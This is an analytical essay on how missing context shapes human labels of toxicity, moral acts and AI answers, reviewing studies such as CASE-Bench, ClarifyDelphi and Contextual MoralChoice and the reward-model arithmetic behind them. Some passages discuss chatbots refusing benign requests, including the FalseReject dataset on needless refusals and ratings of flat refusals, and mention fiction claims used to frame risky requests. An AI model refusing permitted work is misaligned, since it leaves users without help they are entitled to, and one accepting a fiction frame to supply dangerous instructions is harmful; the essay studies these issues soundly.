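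The annotator therefore failed as well, and arguably more seriously. The example shows that a label can change even when the dangerous content stays the same, but it is only one example, and the safety advice may have influenced the label more than the claim of fiction did. A human annotator might not have been misled by either.

A frame can matter even when annotators can't verify it. To decide whether it does, they can suppose that the claim is true and ask whether the harm would remain. Petrol-bomb instructions work just as well if their author really is a novelist, so the annotator can label them unsafe without deciding whether to believe the claim. But if someone who says they are reclaiming a slur really does belong to the group it targets, much of the contempt may disappear, so the annotator needs some evidence that they belong to it.

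Sometimes the text itself contains evidence of its context. A story whose characters and plot depend on a crime is harder to fake than a sentence at the end claiming that the text is fiction, and a joke that only makes sense among friends suggests that the people are friends. Neither is proof, and the labelling policy should specify what annotators do when there is no evidence either way.

The test can also help with requests that look suspicious. In another of Oesterling and colleagues' examples, a user claims to be writing a post-apocalyptic novel, asks how the US government protects critical infrastructure, and adds that a friend with an unusual neurological condition learns best from detailed stories. The chatbot declined to give specifics and mentioned only general measures such as surveillance cameras and access control. The model annotators split about evenly on whether this was safe.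 They could have judged it without working out whether the novel or the friend existed, because anyone can guess that a power station has cameras.

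## How do moral judgments of actions shift when circumstances are added?

Judgments of acts depend on circumstances at least as much as judgments of utterances do. Most people would call setting a fire dangerous, but it is fine at a barbecue and much worse if the aim is revenge. *What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?* (Rao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to study defeasible judgments, which are reasonable given what the judge knows but can be overturned by a further fact. An annotator who labels "setting a fire" as dangerous hasn't made a mistake, even if the fire turns out to have been for a barbecue.

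More facts can reverse the judgment again. Lighting a fire seems acceptable once we learn that the person was camping, then reckless once we learn that the campsite was a field of dry grass. A new premise can undo a moral judgment, though it can't undo a valid mathematical proof. Labels given in context are therefore provisional too, since they are only right for the circumstances the annotator knew about.

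Everybody understands the words "setting a fire", but the annotator doesn't know which fire is meant. With "Keep the hell out", by contrast, people misread the words because they hadn't seen the question.

### How people revise blame

The psychologist Bertram Malle describes blame as the result of a series of questions. Did the person cause the harm, and did they do it intentionally? If it was intentional, what were their reasons? If it was unintentional, should they have prevented it, and could they have?

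Which missing fact is relevant to a moral judgment depends on what is already known about the act, such as whether it was intentional. Suppose a woman breaks her neighbour's window. If she did it on purpose, it matters whether she wanted to steal a television or rescue a child from a fire. If it was an accident, it matters instead whether she was practising golf in a small garden or slipped on ice.

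In six experiments, published in 2019 as *People Systematically Update Moral Judgments of Blame*, Andrew Monroe and Malle asked participants to judge how much blame someone deserved, then to judge again after learning something new about the cause or the person's state of mind. Participants didn't cling to their first answer, and stronger information changed their ratings more. Excusing facts lowered blame about as much as aggravating facts raised it, even when participants were under extra mental load. But they could become biased when judging someone from another social group.

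Kim, Theriault and colleagues (2022) found a less even pattern when new information changed how an earlier act appeared. Participants showed a "positivity bias", revising their judgments more readily when the information made someone look better, partly because some of it led them to attribute the behaviour to the situation instead of the person. Both results may be right, since the studies used different kinds of information. If excuses change judgments more than aggravating facts, labels will tend to become milder as annotators learn more, unless the missing facts are mostly aggravating.

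Asking the same person to rate an action twice shows that people can use a new fact, but it may exaggerate how much they would normally use it. Participants who are told something new just after giving a rating can easily guess that the researchers expect the rating to change.

### What people imagine when they rate "sensitive" information

Privacy surveys often ask people how sensitive they consider some kind of information, such as their medical history, usually without saying who will get it or why. Most people are happy for their doctor to see their medical history but would object if an advertiser bought it.

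*Measuring Privacy* (Martin and Nissenbaum, 2016) asked 569 people to rate how well a series of short descriptions met their expectations of privacy. The descriptions varied who received the information and what they used it for. This method, called a factorial vignette survey, varies each detail independently so that researchers can estimate how much it affects the ratings. For "sensitive" information, the ratings depended heavily on both the recipient and the use.

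Martin and Nissenbaum also looked at Alan Westin's well-known scheme for sorting people into privacy "fundamentalists", "pragmatists" and the "unconcerned". These categories mattered relatively little once the descriptions specified the context. On average, even the "unconcerned" said the descriptions failed to meet their expectations, and people in all three categories largely agreed about what violates privacy.

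So when annotators disagree about an isolated act, they may not have different values. They may be imagining different situations. The share who call an act wrong is

Σ (share who imagine a circumstance) × (share of those who call the act wrong in it)

Suppose that 70% of annotators imagine a campfire when they read "setting a fire", and 5% of them object to it. The other 30% imagine arson, and 95% of them object. Overall, 32% of annotators call the act wrong (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.95). They disagree mostly because they imagine different fires, and nearly all of them would agree about either fire if they knew which one it was.

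Martin and Nissenbaum's results fit this explanation but don't prove it, because the survey measured the effect of stated details, not what people imagine when details are missing. In a related survey about mobile phones, which ran four times between May 2013 and February 2014, Martin collected ratings of 77,480 vignettes from 1,915 people, or about 40 each. People who read 40 similar descriptions in a row will probably notice what changes between them, and may give those details more weight than they would in everyday life.

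### Which missing fact matters most?

*ClarifyDelphi* (Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) trained a language model to generate questions whose answers would most change a moral judgment. If someone offers a cup of coffee, for example, who they offer it to matters much more than when, because offering coffee to a colleague is polite and offering it to a toddler is irresponsible.

To learn which questions are useful, the system imagines answers to them. For each question, a second model writes one answer that should support the usual judgment and one that should weaken it. The system adds each answer to the description of the act and gives both versions to Delphi, a model trained to predict everyday moral judgments. Delphi assigns probabilities to "bad", "ok" and "good". The question earns a higher reward if the two sets of probabilities are further apart, as measured by the Jensen–Shannon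 divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P / M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q / M)

Here P and Q are the two sets of probabilities and M is their average. Suppose Delphi gives the toddler version a 90% chance of "bad" and 10% of "ok", and the colleague version 90% for "good" and 10% for "ok". The average is 45% bad, 10% ok and 45% good. Each half of the formula contributes ½ × 0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.45) = 0.45, so the divergence is 0.9 out of a maximum of 1. A question about when the person offered the coffee has a divergence of zero if Delphi gives the same probabilities whatever the answer.

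To start the training, the team also needed questions written by people. Crowdworkers imagined that a colleague had asked them for advice about a situation, and wrote a question whose answer would help them give it. Five workers did this for each of 6,425 situations, and in only 10% of the situations did more than one worker ask exactly the same question. Given "tipping people decently", three of the five asked in some way about the quality of the service, while another asked whether the person could afford to tip. But when the description said that Jeff had ignored a comment and laughed about it with his boss, four of the five asked what the comment was. People often differ about which fact is missing, so annotators who make unstated assumptions may well make them about different facts.

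Pyatkin and colleagues tested the finished system on 500 situations. They first removed questions that at least two raters had found irrelevant or uninformative. For the remaining questions, raters gave their own moral judgment of the situation, then said whether they could think of one answer to the question that would support that judgment and another that would reverse it.

| Type of question | Could think of a reversing answer | Could think of a supporting answer | Could think of both |
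|---|---|---|---|
| ClarifyDelphi | 47% | 73% | 44% |
| A "why" question | 41% | 60% | 37% |

The system did only slightly better than asking "why". People's reasons for acting are often the most important missing fact, as we would expect from Malle's account when the act is intentional.

For more than half of the system's questions, raters couldn't think of an answer that would reverse their judgment, so many everyday judgments may be harder to overturn than the one about setting a fire. The exceptions raters could imagine aren't necessarily common. Estimating how many isolated labels are wrong would require knowing how often each answer is true.

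The questions that affected Delphi most were not the ones people found most useful. In another version of the system, the researchers generated a list of questions and picked the one with the largest divergence. The imagined answers to these questions reversed Delphi's judgment 33% of the time, compared with 25% for ClarifyDelphi, but human raters could think of both kinds of answer for only 35% of the questions. People could also ask whoever supplies the items such questions, but a model that chooses the questions may miss what matters to people.

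### Half a million excuses and aggravating facts

Rao and colleagues generated the contexts themselves. Their dataset has 115,000 everyday acts and 578,000 contexts, 266,000 meant to make an act more acceptable and 312,000 meant to make it less so. Each context comes with an explanation. For example, letting your mother borrow your car is especially kind if she can't afford one and has a job interview, but dangerous if she has been drinking. Not wanting to be friends with an ex is fine, but harder to defend if you have children to raise together.

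Language models wrote all of these contexts. The team first used output from GPT-3 to train a much smaller model, which then learned from the best of its own output over several rounds. A classifier trained on human ratings removed contexts that seemed not to work, and another filter removed repetitions.

The team then had crowdworkers check a sample of 1,000 contexts. The crowdworkers judged 85.9% of them valid, meaning the context changed the acceptability of the act in the intended direction. They thought 79.5% of the valid contexts made a significant difference and the rest a slight one.

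All three workers agreed on a context's effect in 57% of cases, only two agreed in another 25%, and all three gave different answers in the remaining 18%. So stating the circumstances clearly doesn't guarantee agreement, because people may disagree about how much a fact excuses an action.

The 85.9% also covers only the contexts that passed strict filtering. Raters accepted only 56% of GPT-3's unfiltered contexts. Some were too trivial to matter, such as staying up all night "while in a relationship". Another was meant to make offering people money look worse by adding that the recipient was in a vulnerable financial situation. The researchers counted this as an error because it makes the offer look kinder, but offering money to someone desperate can also be exploitative, depending on what the giver wants in return.

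The contexts may also reflect assumptions about particular countries. When Rao and colleagues asked the model for a circumstance that would make a lack of free speech less acceptable, it gave "in a workplace setting" for Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, but different answers for countries such as China, India and Russia. They see this as a sign of Western bias.

Workers who rated contexts for the classifier read a statement that a circumstance made an act more or less acceptable, along with the reason, and then judged whether it had that effect. This made it fairly easy to agree, since workers could be convinced by a connection they would never have thought of themselves. The ratings are good evidence of which facts people accept as relevant, but to find out how many judgments those facts would change, researchers need people to judge the act with and without them.

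### Twenty dilemmas in four versions

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, ran a small survey. They took an existing collection of dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule and used GPT-4o to write versions with added context. The resulting dataset, Contextual MoralChoice, contains 302 dilemmas. For the survey, they chose 20 that concerned killing, depriving someone of freedom, breaking the law or failing in a duty.

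The 132 unpaid participants saw one version of each dilemma and chose what to do. In one dilemma, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. The table shows how the versions of this dilemma differ and gives the results for all 20 dilemmas. The last column gives the average shift for 22 language models, calculated from the paper's per-company results for the 108 dilemmas that have all four versions.

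| Version | Change to the hostage dilemma | People who chose to break the rule | Shift in people, in points (95% interval) | Average shift in models, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | None | 57% | | |
| Stated benefits | Killing the leader could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes | 65% | 8.3 (4 to 13) | 10 |
| Emotional detail | The hostages scream and beg for help on a recording | 67% | 10.5 (4 to 18) | 6 |
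| Relational change | The hostages are your family | 69% | 12.2 (5 to 19) | 5 |

All three changes made people more willing to break the rule. The survey can't reliably show which had the largest effect, since the shifts differ by at most four points and the intervals overlap almost completely.

No participant saw two versions of the same dilemma, so none could adjust a second answer to please the researchers. But the shifts are only net changes, and some people's judgments may have moved in the opposite direction.

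The results for single dilemmas are very imprecise. If the versions were evenly distributed, about 33 people saw each one. When opinion is evenly split, the standard error is then about nine percentage points for the share choosing an option and about 12 for the difference between two versions. A dilemma could easily appear to shift by ten points even if context had no effect. The average over 20 dilemmas is more reliable.

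Sauter and Schirmer also chose dilemmas that were hard to decide. In the base version of 60% of them, between 30% and 70% of participants chose to break the rule. Context can change such close decisions more easily than settled ones, and participants' choices tended to stay the same when the right answer seemed obvious. Adding context to a random set of everyday acts would probably change fewer labels.

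The instructions to follow their first intuition and not to infer anything the text didn't say may also have affected participants' judgments. Emotional detail might have less effect on people who have time to think, though many paid annotators work quickly too. Of the participants, 71% were under 35 and 86% had a European cultural background, so the effect of a family tie could be larger or smaller in other groups.

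Every change favoured breaking the rule, so the survey doesn't test whether people respond as strongly to facts that favour keeping it. Monroe and Malle's results suggest they would. The survey also had no version with an irrelevant detail, which would have shown how much people's answers change simply because the text changes.

### How the models' choices changed

Sauter and Schirmer gave the dilemmas to the 22 models in November 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. Without added context, 19 of the models usually kept the rule. With context, nearly all of them became more willing to break it, and those that had strongly preferred to keep it shifted about as much as the others.

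The models reacted most to stated benefits and least to family ties, while the ranking for people was the reverse. In a dilemma about banning a controversial user from a social media platform, people's judgments shifted moderately when the text mentioned the harm a ban would prevent, but some models completely reversed their choice. When a soldier had orders to stand down while civilians were in danger, people's judgments shifted a lot, while the models' hardly changed. Sauter and Schirmer suggest this is because developers train models to follow instructions.

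Sauter and Schirmer also checked whether the dilemmas that shifted people's judgments most also shifted each model's most. OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, a small open model, matched people's judgments on only 35% of the base dilemmas, but its shifts matched theirs fairly well, with correlations of 0.52 for stated benefits and 0.61 for emotional detail. GPT-4o-mini matched people's judgments on 65% of the base dilemmas, more than any other model, but its correlations were lower, at 0.40 and 0.50. They conclude that a model's judgments can match people's on the base dilemmas without shifting as people's do when context is added.

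That conclusion is plausible, but the correlations are weak evidence for it. With 20 dilemmas, a correlation needs to be about 0.45 to be statistically significant on its own. Only six of the 66 correlations reach that level, and chance would produce one or two. The estimates of human shifts for individual dilemmas are so imprecise that even a model that reacted exactly like people might get a low score.

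Sauter and Schirmer could also make a model more or less sensitive to context. They recorded how the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct differed between the base and altered versions of about a hundred dilemmas, and averaged the differences. Subtracting this average while the model answered other dilemmas could remove the shift in its judgments entirely, and its scores on general tests fell by only one to three percentage points. Because the researchers did this separately for each type of context, a developer could try to make a model ignore emotional detail but still consider benefits, though someone would first have to decide that this is the right way to judge.

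### Which shifts are reasons and which are biases?

Context is relevant if it changes something the question asks about, and biasing if it changes the answer without changing any such thing. The same fact can be relevant to one question and biasing for another, so classifying it requires knowing what the annotator is supposed to judge.

How much an act's outcome matters depends on the kind of judgment. *Mental states* (Kupfer et al., 2026) reviews experiments in which people judged how wrong an act was mainly by whether the person wanted to cause harm and believed that they would. The actual harm mattered much more when people decided on blame and punishment. They assigned harsher blame and punishment for identical reckless acts when the harm was severe than when it was minor.

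People judge an action more harshly when it causes harm, partly because they infer carelessness from the harm. For example, two drivers might look at their phones for the same two seconds on the same road, and only one might hit a child. Knowing about the accident biases judgments of who was more careless, because the drivers behaved identically, but it is relevant to who owes compensation. Philosophers disagree about whether the driver who hit the child deserves more blame, so annotators asked about blame need instructions on whether to consider the outcome.

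Each of the three changes in Contextual MoralChoice probably affected judgments partly by giving people reasons and partly by biasing them. Sauter and Schirmer intended the version with stated benefits to make the consequences explicit without changing them. But in the hostage dilemma, that version added the benefit of preventing the gang's further crimes, which gave people a new reason to kill the leader. The reminder that innocent people might die added much less, since the base version already said that killing him was the only way to save the hostages.

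The screams on the recording are more likely to bias people, because anyone can guess that hostages are terrified. They could still be relevant if they suggest that the gang is torturing the hostages or about to kill them. Adding a version that gives the same information in plain words, such as "the hostages are in severe distress", could separate the two effects. If people chose to kill the leader more often after reading about the screams than after reading the plain version, the difference would come from the vivid description rather than the facts.

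The family tie is the hardest to classify. Many people believe that parents have special duties to their children, while strict impartialists think that a stranger's life should count just as much. The survey asked participants to choose between actions such as "I kill the leader" and "I refuse to kill the leader", so the 12-point shift shows that a family tie changes what people say they would do. It might change their moral judgments less, since somebody might choose to save their family and still think it wrong to kill for them.

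A family tie can also be relevant for the person acting but not for someone judging the act. A father may have good reason to save his own child first, but a judge shouldn't treat him more leniently because the child is the judge's nephew. An annotator who reads "your family" has to answer from the father's position, while one who labels another person's behaviour is closer to the judge's.

Sauter and Schirmer warn against treating the shifts in human judgment as the ideal for AI models, partly because favouring one's own group may be a bias worth correcting. The same caution applies to labels. If annotators become more lenient when they learn that someone broke the law for a relative, the in-context label is better only if the guideline asks for a judgment in which the relationship matters.

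## Does a user's situation change how people rate AI answers?

When people rate AI answers, the context they lack is usually the user's situation: who the user is, why they are asking, and what they have already said. This context clearly affects whether raters think a risky request is safe, but it seems to have much less effect on which of two ordinary answers they prefer.

### What annotators see

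An AI answer makes little sense without the request it responds to, so annotators nearly always see at least the request. Sometimes that is enough for them to choose between answers without knowing anything else about the user. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read while they chose the more helpful of two answers. In one example, a user asks for interesting flavourings for beef patties. One answer suggests a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix, while the other digresses into the use of mayonnaise as a weapon.

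Most data of this kind therefore lack only some of the context, and projects differ in which parts they leave out. Annotators for *HEART* (2026), a test of emotional support, compared replies to the same dialogue history, so they knew what the distressed person had already said. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people saw a query with two answers side by side and picked the one they would prefer to receive.

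Annotators know the user's purpose best when they are the user. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset of judgments from 3,603 people in five countries, who first judged answers to prompts the researchers supplied and then answers to queries they wrote themselves. For the supplied prompts, they had to imagine a reason for asking, and the researchers instructed them to rely solely on their own opinion. Someone who never cooks, for example, would have to judge a recipe by what they would want from one.

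Other researchers ask annotators to stand in for the user. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025), people rated dialogues they had just taken part in. Outsiders then read a description of the setting and rated the dialogues as if they were the users. An outsider can read every message but still has to guess what the user hoped for.

Researchers can also tell annotators about the user. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) showed annotators a profile of the user's attributes, a prompt and two answers, one personalised. Three annotators judged 3,973 pairings of an attribute with a prompt and marked the attribute as relevant in only about 20% of them. Most of what a developer could tell annotators about a user may therefore be irrelevant to a particular request.

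Safety datasets can deliberately leave the user's situation unspecified. On the annotation form for *FalseReject* (2025), a dataset about needless refusals, annotators judge whether answering for the safe contexts and clarifying the unsafe ones would be more useful than simply refusing. They can then recognise that a request has several possible meanings without having to choose one.

Whether an answer is acceptable can also depend on the operator, the company that builds a product on a model and gives the model its instructions. Frank sexual advice might suit a health service but not a homework site for ten-year-olds. Annotators who don't see the operator's instructions can't tell which kind of product the answer was written for. The two experiments with detailed human ratings described below varied the user's motive or needs, so they provide no direct evidence about operators.

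### One request in two settings

*CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a setting changes judgments of safety. It paired each of 450 risky-looking requests from an existing benchmark with a safe setting and an unsafe one. About 21 annotators labelled each of the 900 combinations as safe or unsafe.

The settings follow contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that the appropriateness of sharing information depends on the situation. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026) lists the theory's five factors: the sender, the person the information is about, the recipient, the type of information, and the conditions under which it is shared. In the paper's example, a woman with a pending citizenship application gets a message saying that her case has been flagged and asking her to call. Giving her social security number to an official who needs it to review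 her case would be appropriate, but here the person receiving it is a scammer, so sharing it would be inappropriate.

An AI answer also gives information to someone under certain conditions. *Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) adapts the safe settings from CASE-Bench into conversations where users explain their requests. One user asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media, which looks like preparation for a scam, then explains that they are taking a marketing course and want to know how influencers' brand voices get copied.

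Sun and colleagues chose the number of annotators with a power analysis, which calculates how many people are needed to detect a difference of a given size. Many of the toxicity experiments used panels of three, which are too small to provide much evidence about a single item. If three annotators all called a request unsafe in one setting and three others all called it safe in the other, a standard test would still give a p-value of 0.1. With 21 annotators in each setting, a rise from six "safe" votes to 15 would give a p-value of about 0.01.

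Across the whole benchmark, the setting had a statistically significant effect on human judgments (p < 0.0001), but the p-value doesn't measure the size of the effect. With about 18,900 judgments, a gap of only three percentage points between the safe and unsafe settings would be enough to produce such a p-value if the judgments were independent. Sun and colleagues call the influence "substantial" and write in their plain-language summary that people judge safety "very differently" depending on the situation.

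The effect varied by type of request. Zheng, Morgan and colleagues report that annotators labelled every request about crimes against children as unsafe in both settings. For three other categories out of 45, the labels didn't differ significantly between settings: evading law enforcement, non-sexual explicit content, and promoting social stereotypes. Perhaps no setting would make some of these requests acceptable, but the safe settings may also have been unconvincing. Each category has only about ten requests, so a small shift could have gone undetected.

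The researchers made the two settings in each pair differ in safety as much as they could, so the benchmark doesn't show how often a real user's situation would reverse the judgment. An ordinary user's situation would probably matter less. Annotators could also treat the setting as fact, while an assistant often has only the user's word for it.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page reports that seven older models' agreement with the human majority ranged from 78% for a 2024 version of GPT-4o to 89% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models have since replaced these two.

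### Motives and refusals

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, reached the apparently opposite conclusion that the user's actual motive has "negligible impact" on how people see an answer. Their 480 participants gave 3,840 sets of ratings for answers to 20 requests. Each request looked harmless and came with a benign motive and a malicious one. A participant might ask how to make fire without matches as a camper learning survival skills, or as a criminal who may need to destroy evidence.

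GPT-4o wrote five answers to each request from the request alone, without knowing the user's motive. One was a full answer, one a flat refusal, one a refusal with a reason, and one a refusal that offered safer information on a related topic (redirection). The fifth, a partial answer, gave general information without usable details and didn't indicate that anything was missing.

Participants played the user and rated each answer on several seven-point scales. For half of them, requests with benign motives got full answers and those with malicious motives got one of the other four types of answer. For the other half, this was reversed.

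The form of the answer explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found it, while the user's motive explained 0.04%. Changing the motive from benign to malicious raised the average rating by 0.07 points.

However, this average conceals two opposite effects. The paper's regressions can be used to work out the average rating of each kind of answer under each motive:

| Answer | Appropriate, benign motive | Appropriate, malicious motive | Satisfied, benign motive | Satisfied, malicious motive |
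|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 6.1 | 5.8 | 5.7 | 5.4 |
| Partial answer | 5.5 | 5.2 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Refusal with a reason | 4.2 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Redirection | 4.1 | 4.4 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Flat refusal | 3.1 | 4.1 | 1.7 | 2.4 |

A malicious motive made full answers seem less appropriate, by 0.31 points, and made the other four seem more appropriate, by 0.45 points on average. Half the ratings were of full answers and half were of the others, so the overall effect of the motive is

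(−0.31 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.07

Participants took the motive into account. As one would expect, they rated a flat refusal about a point more appropriate for a criminal than for a camper. With about 240 ratings of flat refusals under each motive, a difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, though some of the smaller differences in the table could be.

Zheng and colleagues report that participants with malicious motives reacted more negatively to refusals than participants with benign motives. But on average, participants with benign motives rated both flat refusals and refusals with a reason as less appropriate and less satisfying than participants with malicious motives did. The paper's regression has terms for the motive, the form of the answer, their combinations, and whether the answer suited the motive. The last term is determined by the others, so infinitely many sets of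 values for the terms fit the averages equally well. Interpreting one term on its own, as the paper does, is therefore misleading.

The analysis of the other ratings, such as satisfaction and frustration, also tends to understate the effect of the motive. It controls for how far participants thought the chatbot should have complied, which they judged "taking into account the stated motivation". If a bad motive persuaded them that the chatbot should refuse, and this changed their satisfaction, the analysis would attribute the change to their expectations rather than to the motive.

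The form of the answer still mattered more than the user's motive. For a benign request, a partial answer scored 2.4 points higher than a flat refusal on both appropriateness and satisfaction. No change of motive moved either rating by much more than a point. Zheng and colleagues' advice to put more effort into how a model declines makes sense even if motive has some effect.

They also acknowledge that they couldn't check whether participants stayed in role. A participant playing a criminal may rate a refusal as the criminal would, or as a law-abiding person glad the criminal didn't get help. If participants did some of each, the two reactions would partly cancel out and make the motive look less important than it is.

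### Whether to answer, and how the answer feels

CASE-Bench annotators judged as outside observers whether something was safe, while participants in the motive study rated an answer they had just received, mostly on scales about their own reactions. A criminal who gets clear instructions has good reason to be satisfied, even if nobody should have provided them. A user's motive can therefore determine whether an answer is safe but have little effect on how satisfied the user is with it.

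The two studies also used different kinds of requests. CASE-Bench started with requests that looked harmful and added settings that could make them harmless. The motive study started with questions such as how vaccines work and added suspect motives, such as writing a speech that falsely claims vaccines are ineffective. An accurate explanation of vaccines does little to help with that speech, so it's reasonable to think the chatbot should answer anyway. The researchers also screened every answer for harmful content, so participants never saw a full answer that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, the kind for which motive should matter most.

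This suggests that missing context damages some kinds of reward data more than others. Annotators may need to know who will receive an answer to judge whether it is safe, but they may not need to know this to judge which of two refusals is less irritating. However, the studies differ in so many ways that we can't tell how much of the contrast comes from the question annotators were asked. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same people about both safety and satisfaction, for the same answers in the same settings.

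### Ordinary questions with and without the user's details

Most requests aren't risky, but the best answer can still depend on the user. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, give the example "Is coffee good for you?", which needs a different answer if the user has high blood pressure. They had language models write follow-up questions to such requests, with possible answers, and used up to ten question-and-answer pairs as the context. A request for a Swiss holiday itinerary, for instance, might come with the traveller's budget, interests and companions.

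The human part of the study had three conditions. In the first, neither the annotators nor the models that wrote the answers had the context. In the second, only the annotators had it. In the third, both did. In each condition, three annotators compared each pair of answers for 100 requests and three pairs of models, making 2,700 ratings in all. Each annotator saw only one request, in one condition.

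The table gives the number of requests on which most annotators preferred each model, followed by the number of ties. The counts come from the paper's percentages, which leave out requests where all three annotators disagreed.

| Models compared | No context | Only annotators had context | Annotators and models had context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 33 to 40, 9 ties | 38 to 47, 8 ties | 48 to 30, 13 ties |
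| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 47 to 30, 3 ties | 39 to 31, 15 ties | 50 to 22, 18 ties |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 33 to 46, 6 ties | 33 to 45, 12 ties | 43 to 30, 14 ties |

Giving context only to the annotators didn't change the preferred model in any of the three pairs. The preference reversed in two pairs when the models had the context as well. Malaviya and colleagues are right that context can flip rankings, but among human annotators this happened when the models had also written new answers. (Language models acting as judges did change their preferences when only they had the context.)

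One likely reason is that answers written without a particular user in mind will often suit any given user about equally well. If neither answer mentions blood pressure, learning that the user has high blood pressure gives annotators no reason to prefer one. It may make both seem worse, but comparing them wouldn't show that. The rise in ties from 18 to 35 across the three pairs would also fit this explanation.

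Some of the context may also have been unimportant. Other people who checked a sample for the team considered about 76% of the follow-up questions important. Context should have a much larger effect when researchers choose situations because they matter. *PairPref* (2026) tests when an assistant should apply a user's known preferences. For this test, two annotators checked 200 pairs of situations written to call for different treatment. Both confirmed the intended contrast in 180 pairs and saw the opposite contrast in another 16.

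Context made Malaviya and colleagues' annotators slightly more consistent. All three chose different options for 53 of the 300 comparisons without context, and for 32 when only the annotators had it. Average agreement rose by three to five percentage points, although none of the three rises was statistically significant on its own. The researchers also report that annotators with context cited style, tone or length less often.

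But the annotators with context also had to check whether each answer met each of the user's requirements before choosing. This may have made them more consistent and more likely to call a tie, even if the context itself didn't matter much. It probably also drew their attention away from style.

Like the toxicity totals, these counts show only the net change, and many individual judgments may have switched in opposite directions. This would be a serious problem for training data, because a reward model learns from individual comparisons as well as from the overall ranking.

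### Leaving out the earlier messages

Conversations often already contain details about the user. Siro and colleagues directly tested the effect of leaving these out in an experiment with film recommendations, and annotators who didn't see the earlier messages gave more generous ratings. But people, not an AI model, wrote the responses, and recommending a film is a narrow task.

Tannenbaum (2026), in *Beyond the Final Prompt*, estimated how often earlier messages in a conversation affect a model's answer. For 180 conversations, a model answered the user's last message once with the whole conversation and once with only that message. The two answers differed materially in 44.7% of cases, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Answers written with the whole conversation scored about half a point higher on a 0-to-4 scale for satisfying the request.

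An annotator who sees only the last message would often judge the answer against the wrong request. If the message is "Now do the same for my sister", they can't tell what the user wants. That doesn't mean 45% of ratings would change, because both answers might still be good, or both bad. Tannenbaum varied what the model saw, not what annotators saw. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) removed part of the history and had the same answers judged again, but by a language model instead of people.

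A new experiment with people would also need to measure how often they change their minds without any new information. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants returned after three days to compare the same pairs of answers, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. When they had originally thought one answer only slightly better, they did so 59% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

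## What does a reward model learn from judgments made without context?

When annotators judge the same pair of answers twice, they often change their minds, so developers collect many judgments and rely on random errors to cancel out. Collecting more judgments doesn't correct for missing context, because many annotators may imagine the same wrong situation. If they do, the reward model learns their assumptions about the situation along with their opinions of the answers.

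### Two averages

Let s(x, c) be the average score that annotators would give an item x if they knew its context c. Annotators who see only the item have to assume a context. If q(c) is the share who assume context c, then with enough annotators the average score approaches

isolated average = Σ q(c) × s(x, c)

After deployment, the model meets the same item in a different mix of contexts. If p(c) is how often context c really occurs, developers need

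deployment average = Σ p(c) × s(x, c)

The gap between the two averages is

Σ (q(c) − p(c)) × s(x, c)

The number of annotators doesn't appear in this formula. The gap closes if annotators assume each context as often as it occurs, or if context makes no difference to the judgment. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel by chance.

In the earlier example about setting a fire, 70% of annotators imagined a campfire and 30% imagined arson, so 32% called the act wrong. Suppose the model is deployed on a camping forum, where 95% of the fires are campfires. Annotators who saw the context would then call the act wrong only 9.5% of the time (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95), which is 22.5 percentage points lower. Using 1,000 annotators instead of ten would reduce the standard error of the isolated average from about 15 points to about 1.5, but it would not reduce this gap. A developer with ten annotators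 might suspect that the 32% figure is unreliable, while one with 1,000 would be confident in it even though it is more than three times too high.

Requests to AI models often leave room for such assumptions. Malaviya and colleagues collected 3,580 requests from five datasets used to test language models, and all three models they used labeled 1,881 of them (53%) as needing more context. Missing context isn't always a serious problem. GPT-4o classified 76% of the requests as open-ended, such as one for a summary of recent work on mRNAs, but only 18% as missing essential information, such as "What is the best team in the league?"

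Models also make assumptions. Malaviya and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate how well GPT-4o's answers, written without context, would suit different users. The answers seemed to suit people with a basic knowledge of the topic better than experts, and Western, better-off, and young or middle-aged users better than others. Human ratings for 75 requests correlated with Gemini's at 0.65 for age and 0.53 for culture, but only 0.28 for income, so the finding about income has the weakest support. GPT-4o might have picked up these defaults from annotators who pictured such users or from the text it was trained on, but the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

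### Which context cancels out

Developers usually train reward models on comparisons between two answers. The standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each answer a reward r and predicts annotators' choices from the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

If the rewards are equal, the model predicts that half of annotators will choose A. The prediction rises to 73% if A's reward is higher by 1 and to 95% if it is higher by 3. Training adjusts the rewards until these predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

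Since only the difference matters, anything that raises or lowers both rewards equally drops out. If a context c adds g(c) to each, then

(r(A) + g(c)) − (r(B) + g(c)) = r(A) − r(B)

Leaving out context therefore harms the data only when that context favours one answer over the other. In the earlier coffee example, not knowing about the user's high blood pressure does no harm if the condition makes both answers worse by the same amount.

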